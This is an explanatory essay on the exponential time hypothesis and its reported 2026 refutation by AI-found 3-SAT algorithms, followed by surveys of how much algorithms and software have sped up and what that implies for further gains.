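Trying every way to set n true-or-false variables takes 2ⁿ steps, but faster algorithms for 3-SAT have existed for decades. One from 1985 takes about 1.618ⁿ steps, according to *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026). *Algorithmic Lower Bounds* (Kovacs-Deak, 2021) lists later ones, including one that takes 1.3303ⁿ steps and a randomized one that takes 1.308ⁿ. By 2026 the record for randomized methods was about 1.307ⁿ. With 10¹⁸ steps, exhaustive search can handle 59 variables, the 1985 algorithm 86, and the 1.307ⁿ method 154.

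All these algorithms take exponential time. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this is unavoidable. Their exponential time hypothesis (ETH) states that there is a constant c > 0 such that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem with n variables in 2^(cn) steps. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) gives the original form, which also allows the algorithm an extra factor that is polynomial in the length of the input. If ETH were true, researchers might still lower the base from 1.307 to 1.1 or 1.01, but they could not get below some fixed number above 1. ETH is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which would allow a running time of 2^(√n).

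The strong form, SETH, concerns k-SAT, in which each condition has up to k alternatives instead of three. Kovacs-Deak gives a randomized running time of 2^(n − n/k) for it, which saves a tenth of the exponent when k is 10 but only a hundredth when k is 100. SETH states that the saving must shrink toward zero as k grows, whatever the algorithm. Formally, for every ε > 0 there is a k such that no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. Vyas and Williams point out in *On Super Strong ETH* that researchers had tried many kinds of algorithm, and none was known to save more than a constant multiple of n/k from the exponent.

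### How one assumption closed many problems

A *reduction* translates one problem into another. For example, 3-SAT can be translated into the clique problem, which is to find the largest group of points in a network that are all linked to one another, like the 300 Facebook friends. We draw three points for each condition, one for each alternative, and link two points if they come from different conditions and do not contradict each other. The conditions "a or b or not c" and "not a or c or d" give six points and seven links, because two of the nine possible pairs are contradictory (a with not a, and not c with c).

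If there are m conditions, a group of m mutually linked points contains one alternative from each. No two of these alternatives conflict, so they can all be true together, and the 3-SAT problem has a solution. Conversely, any solution makes at least one alternative in each condition true, and picking one true alternative from each gives a group of m mutually linked points.

The network has 3m points. If an algorithm could find the largest group among N points in 2^(o(N)) steps, which means fewer than 2^(εN) for every ε > 0 once N is large enough, it could solve 3-SAT in 2^(o(m)) steps. This doesn't yet contradict ETH, because a problem with n variables can have on the order of n³ conditions. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane therefore used the *sparsification lemma*, which replaces the original problem with at most 2^(δn) others, each with at most a constant times n conditions. δ can be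 as small as we like, but a smaller δ requires a larger constant. The clique algorithm would solve all of these problems in 2^(δn + o(n)) steps, which is impossible under ETH if δ is smaller than the c in ETH. So if ETH is true, every algorithm for clique takes exponential time in the number of points.

SETH also set limits for problems that already have polynomial algorithms. The orthogonal vectors problem starts with two lists of N rows, each a string of 0s and 1s. The goal is to find one row from each list such that the two never have a 1 in the same place. Checking every pair takes N² comparisons, and SETH implies that no method can do much better.

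To see why, divide the n variables of a k-SAT problem into two halves. Each half has 2^(n/2) possible settings, about a million if n is 40. For each setting of the first half, write a row with a 0 for each condition the setting satisfies and a 1 for each it does not. Do the same for the second half. If a row from the first half and a row from the second have no 1 in the same place, every condition is satisfied by at least one of the two settings, so together they are a solution. With N = 2^(n/2), an algorithm that found such a pair in N^1.9 steps would solve k-SAT in about 2^(0.95n) steps for every k, which would contradict SETH.

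Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk used SETH to reach a similar conclusion about edit distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one text into another. A known algorithm computes it in about n² steps, and they showed that one with a lower exponent would refute SETH.

Such a result offered researchers a reason why they had failed to improve an algorithm. Paturi (2018), in *Genesis of ETH and SETH*, called this the "explanatory value" of the two hypotheses. But the hypotheses were based largely on the limits of known methods. Vassilevska Williams and Williams (2024), in *Some Improved SAT Algorithms*, taught students why people believed in ETH and SETH by going through the best techniques for solving SAT.

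### The refutation

On October 16, 2026, an internal research version of Anthropic's model Claude found an algorithm that refutes ETH. It wrote 14 million tokens (word fragments) without human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. OpenAI dated its paper October 17 and announced the result on October 26, and Anthropic published its paper soon afterwards.

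Both algorithms are deterministic. They also solve a harder problem than 3-SAT, since they count the solutions instead of only deciding whether one exists. For every fixed k, they do this for k-SAT in

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the input. The O stands for some fixed constant times the expression in brackets. The ratio log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for every c > 0 the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn). This refutes ETH. It also refutes SETH, because SETH implies ETH.

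Both companies formalised their results in Lean. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound, as Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A proof checker confirms only the statement it is given, so Szeider compared OpenAI's formal statement with the intended theorem. It was correct, and the weaker bound is still low enough to refute ETH. Within two days Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs. OpenAI also arranged for Ryan Williams and the two people who had proposed ETH, Impagliazzo and Paturi, to study its proof.

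### How the algorithm works

OpenAI's paper contains two algorithms. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains the one in the main text with an example small enough to check by hand.

The algorithm starts from a simple way to count solutions. Each condition scores 1 if a given setting of the variables satisfies it and 0 if not. The product of these scores is 1 if the setting is a solution and 0 otherwise, so adding up the products for all 2ⁿ settings gives the number of solutions.

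This sum is much easier to compute if the variables fall into separate groups. Suppose 100 variables form two groups of 50, and no condition involves variables from both. One can then count the solutions for each group and multiply the two counts. This requires checking 2 × 2⁵⁰ settings instead of 2¹⁰⁰, a reduction by a factor of about 560 trillion.

Hard problems don't separate like this, so the algorithm alters them until they do. It introduces a number T and replaces some of the variables in some of the conditions with mixtures that depend on T. At T = 0, each mixture is the original variable.

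The example has three variables, x, y and z, and two conditions, "x or y" and "y or z". Five of the eight settings satisfy both conditions. Both conditions involve y, so the problem does not split into independent parts. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the score of "y or z" is 1 − (1 − y)(1 − z). We then replace y with (1 − T)y + Tz, but only in the second condition. If z is true, the second score is still 1, and "x or y" holds in three of the four settings, so they contribute 3 to the sum. If z is false, the second score becomes (1 − T)y. Only the two settings with y true contribute, and each contributes 1 − T. The whole sum is therefore 3 + 2(1 − T), or 5 − 2T.

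At T = 1 the second condition becomes "z or z", which no longer contains y. The problem then separates into one group with x and y, which has three solutions, and another with z, which has one. Their product is 3, which agrees with the formula. The sum is linear in T with slope −2, so the value the algorithm needs, at T = 0, is 3 + 2 = 5, the correct count.

With more variables, the sum is a polynomial of higher degree in T. Values at d + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree d, and fewer points are enough if its derivatives (its slope, the rate at which the slope changes, and so on) are also known at each point. The algorithm therefore computes the sum and its derivatives at a few values of T where the problem separates, then uses them to calculate the sum at T = 0.

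To keep the degree low, the algorithm first limits each variable to at most three conditions. It applies the sparsification lemma, then makes several copies of each variable that still appears too often and adds conditions that force the copies to agree.

A hard problem never separates completely at any one value of T. The algorithm gets around this by letting conditions depend on other groups through a few summaries, such as how many variables in a group are true. It tries every combination of values the summaries could take. Once these values are fixed, the groups are independent and the algorithm can count each one separately.

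The derivatives are harder to compute than the sum because the problem separates exactly at the chosen value of T but not at nearby values. In the example, the slope depends on the difference between z and y, which are in different groups at T = 1.

The running time has three parts: counting within each group, going through the summaries and computing the derivatives. Smaller groups need more summaries, and fewer values of T require more derivatives at each. OpenAI's model found a construction that balances all three parts. Each group contains a fraction of the variables proportional to (log log n)² / √log n, and the exponent of the running time is n times the same expression. OpenAI's second algorithm, which combines tables of numbers along a network, removes one factor of log log n and gives the bound stated above.

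Kintali's simpler proof follows the first plan. Cook lists its four ingredients: sparsification and bounded occurrences, which prepare the conditions; spectral replacement, which replaces variables with mixtures; and rational interpolation, which recovers the count at T = 0.

Anthropic's algorithm instead turns counting into a calculation on a network of K nodes, as Majdoddin (2026) explains in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*. Each node has a table of numbers, and each pair of nodes shares a string of bits on which the two must agree. The algorithm arranges the nodes in a grid and rewrites the tests for agreement as an exact sum of positive and negative terms. For each term, it merges either the rows or the columns of the grid, whichever takes less work, then applies the same procedure to the smaller network.

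This recursion accounts for the √log n in the bound. Each further level roughly squares the number of nodes, K, doubling log K. It also lowers the exponent, measured per shared bit, by a factor of about √2. The exponent is therefore proportional to 1/√log K, and K can be as large as a fixed power of the number of conditions. The factor log log n comes from the sparsification lemma. If the number of conditions is at most a constant times n, the algorithm doesn't need the lemma and the exponent is only O(n / √log n).

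### How slowly the advantage appears

The bound contains an unspecified constant. The earlier algorithm takes 1.307ⁿ steps, which is about 2^(0.386n). If the constant is 1 and the logarithms have base 2, the new bound is lower once log₂ log₂ n / √log₂ n drops below 0.386. This happens near n = 2⁵⁵⁸, or about 10¹⁶⁸, which is far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

| Variables (n) | New bound, with constant 1 | Earlier algorithm |
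|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2^(1.05n) | 2^(0.386n) |
| 1 million | 2^(0.97n) | 2^(0.386n) |
| 10⁸⁰ | 2^(0.49n) | 2^(0.386n) |
| 10¹⁶⁸ | 2^(0.386n) | 2^(0.386n) |
| 10³⁰⁰ | 2^(0.32n) | 2^(0.386n) |

For 1,000 variables, the new bound is higher than even the 2ⁿ of exhaustive search. OpenAI's paper uses natural logarithms, which lower the crossover to about 2²⁶¹, or 5 × 10⁷⁸. Changing the base acts like a small change in the constant, but it moves the crossover by almost 90 powers of ten.

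The real constant is much larger than 1. Dias and Lima calculate how many variables OpenAI's general bound needs before it beats exhaustive search, which is far easier to beat than 1.307ⁿ. With natural logarithms and a constant of 2, it needs about 10³² variables. A constant of 3 raises this to 10¹²⁶, and a constant of 10 raises it to 10³⁵¹⁷. They also trace the constants through OpenAI's proof for problems with a limited number of conditions per variable, and find that it guarantees a gain over exhaustive search only when the number of variables and conditions, written in binary, has more than a billion digits.

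According to Majdoddin, both companies state in their papers that their algorithms are not meant to be run. Anthropic adds that its bound in terms of the number of conditions, m, beats exhaustive search only when log m is above 8,000. The threshold for beating the best earlier algorithms is higher still, and Majdoddin puts it at 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables for general 3-SAT.

The improvements that followed left the algorithm far from practical use. Within days Majdoddin, working with Claude models, had lowered the crossover for problems with equal numbers of variables and conditions from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ conditions to about 2⁴²⁰. The new estimate for general 3-SAT was 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables. Majdoddin also proved that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, if one counts only the largest term in the running time. Better constants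 cannot remove that barrier, so a practical version would need a different idea.

Dias and Lima found lower bounds on the running time of one form of OpenAI's first algorithm, which scores every condition directly. On random 3-SAT problems with more than three conditions per variable, this form almost always takes at least 2^(c√n) steps for some constant c > 0. It takes at least 2^(cn^(1/3)) steps even on simple chains of conditions whose solutions are easy to count by other means. Neither bound applies to OpenAI's second algorithm.

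### What the refutation leaves standing

P versus NP is still open. A running time is polynomial if, when it is written as a power of 2, the exponent is at most a constant times log n. For a million variables, log₂ n is about 20, while the exponent in the new bound is 967,000 even if the hidden constant is 1.

The new algorithms also don't help with every NP-complete problem. Fortnow points out on Computational Complexity that they give nothing new for Subset Sum, which asks whether some of n given numbers add up to a target, or for the travelling salesman problem. The best algorithms for these still take roughly 2^(n/2) and 2ⁿ steps. Translating either problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. A natural translation of the travelling salesman problem has a variable for each pair of a city and a position in the tour, or n² variables for n cities. Even n log n variables would be too many,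 because the exponent in the new bound would become about n√log n × log log n, which is more than n. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same obstacle for several network problems in which the chosen points must be connected. Subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require a 3-SAT algorithm that takes 2^(n^o(1)) steps, and the new bound is far larger.

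Results that researchers had derived from ETH or SETH lost their support, but that did not make them false, because a false assumption can imply a true conclusion. The outcome varied from problem to problem.

Some of these limits turned out to be false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* notes that the refutation of ETH gives subexponential algorithms for independent set, the problem of finding a large group of points with no links between them. Clique is the same problem with links and gaps exchanged, so its exponential lower bound is wrong too. Cluster Editing asks whether adding or removing at most k links can turn a network into separate groups, each with every possible link inside it. Researchers had used ETH to rule out algorithms for this problem whose running time is 2^(o(k)) times a polynomial. The refutation removed that argument but did not provide such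 an algorithm. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) now gives one, which required a new translation of the problem into 3-SAT.

Majdoddin observes that the refutation also disproves a hypothesis about Max-3-SAT with few conditions per variable. Max-3-SAT is the problem of finding the largest number of conditions that can hold together. In November 2026 Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Or Zamir refuted another hypothesis, about the time needed to find a clique of fixed size k.

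The lower bound for orthogonal vectors still has support from a hypothesis that remains open. This hypothesis states that for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves satisfiability with conditions of any length in 2^((1−ε)n) steps times a polynomial in the number of conditions. Dividing the variables into two halves works for conditions of any length, so the hypothesis implies that no algorithm solves orthogonal vectors in N^1.9 steps times a polynomial in the length of the rows. This bound is weaker than the one SETH gave because the argument doesn't cover very short rows without a sparsification lemma, and nobody has a suitable one for conditions of unlimited length.

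Many other limits survive in a slightly weaker form under an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proves that this hypothesis is equivalent to saying that for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps. The new algorithms are consistent with this, because √log n grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

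They also show how to convert old results. One example is the Hamiltonian cycle problem on planar networks, which asks for a closed route that visits every point exactly once. A known reduction turns a 3-SAT problem with s variables and conditions into a planar network of about s² points. An algorithm that took 2^(N^0.49) steps on N points would therefore solve 3-SAT in about 2^(s^0.98) steps, which the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out. ETH had ruled out 2^(o(√N)) steps for the planar problem, and the Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out 2^(N^(1/2−ε)) for every ε > 0. Brunner and colleagues contrast this slightly weaker bound with a *WIRED* headline's claim that the breakthrough had made decades of research "irrelevant".

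The Satisfiability Hypothesis cannot support finer distinctions that ETH could, such as the one between running times of 2^k and 2^(k log k). Szeider has proposed a separate hypothesis about a special form of clique to restore some of these results. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* rebuilds others on the assumption that, roughly, no algorithm can find a clique of size k in a running time whose exponent of n stays fixed as k grows.

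ETH had been useful evidence for the exhaustion claim because it implied that a whole family of faster algorithms did not exist, and people had even used it to argue that self-improving software would soon reach its limits. It no longer supports the claim, because it proved false after withstanding 27 years of attempts to find better algorithms. It was only slightly wrong, however, because the saving in the exponent is smaller than any fixed power of n and begins at input sizes too large for any computer to store.

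## How much algorithms and software have improved so far

Many earlier discoveries made real calculations thousands or millions of times faster, unlike the algorithms that refuted ETH. Several researchers have tried to measure how common such gains are, but their answers depend on which problems they count and how large they assume the inputs to be.

### A survey of 113 problems

The broadest survey is Sherry and Thompson's *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021). They listed the problems that textbook authors thought important enough to discuss, using 57 textbooks from 11 branches of computing, going back to the 1960s. This gave 113 "algorithm families", each containing all the known algorithms for one problem. They then searched more than 1,137 research papers for the first algorithm in each family and every later one that lowered the growth rate of the worst-case running time. The average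 family had 1.44 such improvements.

One family of algorithms finds the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. Ulf Grenander posed the problem in 1977 with a brute-force method that takes about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Within two years Grenander had reduced this to n² and another researcher to n log n, and in 1982 Jay Kadane found a method that takes about n steps. For a million numbers, at a billion steps a second, the first method would take about 32 years and the last a thousandth of a second. No further improvement in the growth rate is possible, because any method has to read all n numbers.

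Most algorithm families did much worse, and about half improved little or not at all. But 14% improved enormously, typically because a polynomial algorithm replaced an exponential one. This happened, for example, with the problem of finding the order for multiplying a long chain of matrices that takes the fewest operations.

Sherry and Thompson compared these gains with the growth in processor speed between 1978 and 2017, measured by a standard test called SPECint. The result depends on input size.

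| Input size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% a year |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% a year |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% a year |

At 15% a year, speed doubles about every five years. The median family beats hardware only when inputs reach about a trillion items.

These yearly rates are averages over a few large jumps. The largest-sum problem gained a factor of a trillion (for a million numbers) in five years and has gained nothing since, so its average rate does not predict its future gains. Researchers improved 34% of the known families in the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms had become optimal, that the easier discoveries had already happened, or that researchers had moved to approximate methods, but they could not tell which explanation was right. *Algorithm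 Improvement* (2022), a keynote talk on the same kind of data, adds some support for the idea that some algorithms had become optimal. It reports that nearly two-thirds of the problems already have algorithms whose growth rate matches a known lower bound. A family with no improvements may therefore have started at its limit.

The survey counts theoretical steps, and an algorithm with a lower growth rate can have a larger constant factor, so Sherry and Thompson worked out the constant factors for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families. Including them hardly changed the measured gains. Constant factors may reduce the gains more in the other 35%, since complicated algorithms, such as the best methods for matrix multiplication, are both harder to analyse and more likely to have large constants.

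Choosing problems from textbooks probably makes progress look faster than it is for computing as a whole, because textbooks favour problems that somebody has solved neatly. David Mytton, who writes about the energy use of computers, asks in *Paper notes* how many published algorithms ordinary programmers ever use. Other choices make progress look slower. The survey leaves out heuristics and approximate methods, which are widely used in practice. It also counts a move from one exponential algorithm to another as no improvement. That rule excludes, for example, the method that solves a 20-city travelling salesman problem several hundred million times faster than trying every tour.

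### Measured speed in six fields

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected performance results for satisfiability, board games, factoring, physics simulations, optimisation and machine learning. In these fields, the performance gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware.

Rates of improvement varied widely. In satisfiability competitions, which run rival programs on the same hardware, performance rose by 5% to 15% a year. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades (a player with a 50-point lead can expect to score about 57%), and hardware seemed to account for about half of that gain. Go programs improved by about one handicap stone a year, again with about half due to hardware. Progress was fastest in mixed integer programming, which finds the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers,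 such as how many lorries to send to each depot. Some of these programs roughly doubled in speed every year on fixed hardware.

The largest gain was in simulations of magnetic materials. Between 1970 and 1995, better algorithms made them ten million times faster and better hardware made them a thousand times faster. But this estimate comes from a report that argued for funding large simulations, and Grace warns that its examples were probably chosen because they showed fast progress. Such choices can matter a lot. Progress on satisfiability looked much faster when researchers picked the test problems afterwards than it did in the competitions. The competition figure of 5% to 15% a year is among the lowest in the study and one of the most trustworthy.

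Grace found mostly smooth progress from year to year, whereas Sherry and Thompson found rare, large jumps. The two results are compatible because a working chess or optimisation program contains many algorithms and heuristics, and its developers keep making small changes that don't alter any algorithm's growth rate.

Neither study shows how fast software would improve if hardware stood still. The essay *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* gives this as the most plausible explanation for why the two have improved at similar rates: good ideas for algorithms are always plentiful, but researchers need faster computers to try them out. If so, past rates overstate what software could achieve on fixed hardware. The essay suggests testing this by comparing parallel and serial algorithms. Single processors had stopped getting much faster while parallel hardware kept improving, so if the explanation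 is right, parallel algorithms should have continued to advance while serial ones slowed down.

The effort behind the gains is also largely unknown. Grace recorded mainly results, because it is hard to find out how many people worked on a problem or how much they borrowed from others. An improvement of 10% a year would have different implications depending on whether it took five people or five thousand.

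### Old problems that gave way

Averages also don't show what happened to the most heavily studied problems. Four of them had algorithms or conjectured limits that stood for about 15 to 40 years before people beat them without using AI.

| Problem | Earlier running time | Later running time | Age of the earlier record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring a number N | e^√(ln N ln ln N), 1977 | e^(1.92 (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3)), early 1990s | About 15 years |
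| Maximum flow through m links | About m^1.5, 1998 | m^(1+o(1)), 2022 | 24 years, apart from tiny gains |
| Shortest paths with n points and m links | m + n log n, 1980s | m log^(2/3) n, 2025 | About 40 years |
| Adding to a hash table with a fraction δ free | 1/δ, conjectured optimal in 1985 | log²(1/δ), 2025 | 40 years |

**Factoring.** The RSA cipher is secure only if it is hard to find the prime factors of a large number. In August 1977, Martin Gardner challenged readers of his *Scientific American* column to decode a message protected by a 129-digit number, now known as RSA-129. Ron Rivest, one of the cipher's inventors, had estimated that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. In April 1994, a team factored RSA-129 after eight months of work by about 600 volunteers.

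They used the quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance had invented in 1981. The number 1,649 illustrates the method. Squaring 41 and 43 and subtracting 1,649 from each leaves 32 and 200. Neither is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². Multiplying 41 by 43 gives 1,763, which is 114 more than 1,649. So 114² and 80² leave the same remainder when divided by 1,649, and 1,649 must divide their difference, which is 34 × 194. Euclid's method finds that the greatest common divisor of 34 and 1,649 is 17, which gives the factorization 17 × 97. For large numbers, the hard part is finding enough remainders like 32 and 200 that have only small prime factors. The sieve finds them without testing each candidate separately.

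The forecast, often cited as proof of how much new algorithms can achieve, was too pessimistic even for its time. The paper in which Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman presented the cipher gave a formula for the number of steps needed by the fastest method they knew, an unpublished one by Richard Schroeppel. For RSA-129, the formula gives about 6 × 10¹⁷ steps, or 19,000 years at a million steps a second. The 1994 calculation took about 5,000 years' worth of computing at a million instructions a second, spread over some 1,600 machines. Most of the gap between quadrillions of years and eight months therefore came from a bad estimate and from using more and faster computers.

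The number field sieve, which several mathematicians developed from an idea John Pollard had in 1988, was a larger advance. It reduced the main term in the exponent from a square root to a cube root. At 129 digits, the two formulas in the table give almost the same number of steps. At 250 digits, the size of a number that researchers factored in 2020, the number field sieve needs about 260 times fewer steps. At 617 digits, a common size for RSA today, it needs about 800 million times fewer, though factoring a number that large is still far beyond current capabilities. These ratios ignore lower-order terms.

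The **maximum flow** problem is to find how much traffic can pass from one point of a network to another when each link has a limited capacity. Researchers have studied it since the 1950s. In 1998 Andrew Goldberg and Satish Rao found an algorithm that takes about m^1.5 steps on networks with few links per point, where m is the number of links. An improvement in 2021 lowered that exponent by only 1/328. A year later Li Chen, Rasmus Kyng and four colleagues lowered it to 1 + o(1), which approaches 1 as the network grows, for whole-number capacities that are not extremely large. Any algorithm has to read all m links, so the exponent can fall hardly any further.

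On a network with m links, the best earlier methods took about √m rounds and recalculated the whole flow in each one, which took about m steps. The new algorithm takes about m rounds, but each changes the flow only around a single loop of links, and a data structure finds a suitable loop without going through the whole network. For a million links, the formulas give a billion steps for the earlier methods and, for the new algorithm, a million steps multiplied by a hidden factor that grows slowly with m. Because of that factor and the complexity of the data structure, the practical speedup is much smaller than a thousandfold, if there is any.

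**Shortest paths.** In 1959 Edsger Dijkstra published the standard method for finding the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others. It repeatedly picks the unprocessed point nearest the start and checks the links leading out of it. This effectively sorts the points by distance, and sorting n points by comparisons takes about n log n steps. With data structures from the 1980s, the whole method takes about m + n log n steps, where m is the number of links.

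Getting below this "sorting barrier" requires finding the distances without putting them in order. Ran Duan and three colleagues did so in 2023 for networks whose links run in both directions. Duan, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths*, then did it for networks with one-way links. Their algorithm sometimes updates all the points near the edge of the explored region for a few rounds instead of picking the nearest one, then keeps only the edge points that lead to many others. This leaves fewer points to put in order. *A Faster Undirected Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm* (September 2026) improved on the 2023 method. Most of that method's running time went into preparation, which ran a separate local search from each of the n points. The new algorithm replaces these with one search of the whole network.

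The saving in 2025 was small. For a network with a million points and two million links, the formula for Dijkstra's method gives about 22 million steps and the new one about 15 million. With five million links, Dijkstra's gives 25 million and the new one 37 million, so Dijkstra's method is still better there, even before constant factors are included.

**Hash tables.** A hash table stores each item at a position calculated from the item itself, so a program can find it again almost immediately. Quanta Magazine's *Scientists Find Optimal Balance of Data Storage and Time* traces the idea to an internal IBM paper that Hans Peter Luhn wrote in 1953. If the position is already full, the program tries others. If it tries them at random when 1% of the table is free, it needs 100 tries on average to find a space. In 1985 Andrew Yao conjectured that no method could do substantially better than random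 tries, provided it puts each item in the first free position it tries and never moves the item afterwards.

In 2025 Martín Farach-Colton, Andrew Krapivin and William Kuszmaul disproved Yao's conjecture. One of their methods divides the table into sections of decreasing size and gives each item only a few tries in one section before moving on to the next. The number of tries grows as the square of log(1/δ), where δ is the fraction of positions that are free. When only one position in 10,000 is free, random tries need 10,000 attempts on average, while the square of log₂ 10,000 is 177, though constant factors make the real number larger. Another of their methods needs even fewer tries, but it doesn't always put an item in the first free position it finds. Krapivin started the work as an undergraduate, without knowing about the conjecture.

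### The same arithmetic, 53,000 times faster

Programs can also become much faster without any new algorithm in the theorist's sense. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, argue that much future growth in computing speed will have to come from better software, algorithms and chip designs, because transistors cannot shrink much further. Their main example is a short program that multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices by the school method. Mytton gives their figures as a 47-fold speedup from rewriting it in another language and a 62,806-fold speedup after full tuning.

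Leiserson (2018) had taught an earlier version of the experiment to MIT students in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*. The computer had 18 processor cores and could perform at most 836 billion operations a second. Every version of the program in the table performs the same multiplications and additions, about 137 billion in total.

| Version | Time in seconds | Gain over the previous version | Total gain |
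|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | | 1 |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 9 |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 18 |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5 | 118 |
| Compiler optimisation | 54.6 | 3.3 | 385 |
| All 18 cores | 3.04 | 18 | 6,921 |
| Work divided into blocks | 1.79 | 1.7 | 11,772 |
| Blocks within blocks | 1.30 | 1.4 | 16,197 |
| Automatic vector instructions | 0.70 | 1.9 | 30,272 |
| Vector instructions written by hand, and other tuning | 0.39 | 1.8 | 53,292 |

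Python is slow because another program, the interpreter, has to read and carry out each instruction. Java reduces this overhead, and C avoids it because a compiler translates the whole program into machine code before it runs.

The next gain came from swapping two lines to change the order of the program's loops. The computer stores each matrix row by row and fetches numbers from memory in blocks of eight. The first C program went down the columns of the second matrix, where successive numbers are 4,096 places apart, so it used one number from each block and often had to fetch the same block again later. With the loops reordered, the program moves along the rows and uses all eight. The worst loop order took 17 times as long as the best, even though both take the same number of steps on paper.

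Dividing the work into blocks also reduces memory traffic. Calculating 4,096 entries of the result as one long row takes 16.8 million reads and writes. Calculating 4,096 entries arranged in a 64-by-64 square takes only 528,384, because the program uses each number many times while that number is still in the small, fast memory next to the processor. Vector instructions, which produced most of the remaining gain, apply one operation to several numbers at once.

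These are all constant-factor gains, and together they far exceed what any structural shortcut could achieve for matrices of this size. Strassen's method would cut the number of multiplications by a factor of five. Even an algorithm with the optimal exponent of 9/4 and no hidden constants would cut the work by a factor of only 512. The second premise of the exhaustion argument, that large gains come from structural shortcuts, is therefore false for this program.

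But the starting point was unusually slow, and Leiserson told the students not to expect gains as large as 53,292-fold in general. Anyone doing serious work with large matrices calls a library that experts have already tuned, and Intel's took 0.41 seconds on the same machine. An engineer reports in *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* that calling such a library from Python multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices more than 3,000 times faster than plain loops did. The engineer's other example is more typical of ordinary software. Rewriting a company's recommendation program in C cut its running time from about a second to less than a hundredth of a second.

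### Why slow software persists

For decades programmers could ignore such waste because the next computer would make up for it. Leiserson compares two Apple computers that sold for similar prices, one from 1977 that ran at 1 million cycles a second and one from 2004 that ran at 1.8 billion. If a programmer spent a year doubling a program's speed, customers gained little, because faster computers would soon have sped it up anyway. That year was better spent adding features or making the code easier to understand and test.

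Clock speeds stopped rising at their old rate after about 2004 because faster chips would have produced too much heat. Manufacturers instead used extra transistors to add cores and vector units. Old programs don't benefit from these until somebody adapts them, so each new generation of hardware can add to the computing power they leave unused.

Programmers also save time by building on code that was written for something else. *If transistors can't get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter*, an article from MIT CSAIL, where Leiserson works, gives the example of a program that has to recognise only "yes" and "no". The quickest way to write it is to adapt one that recognises thousands of words. If each layer of reused code is 80% as efficient as code written for the purpose, no single layer looks worth replacing, but 20 layers together are about 1% as efficient.

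Removing the waste takes skilled work, and there is no standard way to do it. *Software Performance Engineering*, a seminar report by Ding, Leiserson and colleagues, calls the subject a "fragmented discipline". The work is most valuable for programs that run on a very large scale. Thompson notes in the MIT CSAIL article that even small improvements save companies like Google and Amazon a lot of money. The programs that use the most computing power have therefore probably had the most tuning already, and the largest remaining gains are likely to be in less important software.

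Gains of this kind also run out. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* predicts that they will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and bring diminishing returns. The Python version of the matrix program, for example, used less than a thousandth of 1% of the machine's peak speed, so there was room to make it more than 100,000 times faster. The final version used 41.7%, so further tuning can make it at most 2.4 times faster on that machine, unless someone finds a way to do less arithmetic.

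## Inferring what is left to find

An engineer can compare the matrix program's speed with the machine's peak speed to see how much faster the program could run. For structural shortcuts, only a matching lower bound shows how much improvement is left, and many famous problems don't have one. People therefore estimate what remains from how much effort recent discoveries took, how long able people have failed to find more, and how far apart the known bounds are. Since October 2026, they can also use the results of an AI system's attempts at thousands of open problems.

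### The rising cost of ideas

The best-known evidence that discoveries require more research over time comes from economics. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) measures research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the amount of research that went into it. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year from the early 1970s, but keeping up this pace took 18 times as much research by 2014. For the United States economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years. The usual explanation is that researchers make the easy discoveries first.

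Algorithms show some of the same pattern, since the share of textbook problems that researchers improved was highest in the 1970s. But transistor counts kept doubling because companies kept paying for more research, so the chip data do not show that ideas ran out. AI systems could increase research effort much faster than universities can by training more people. How much this would help depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

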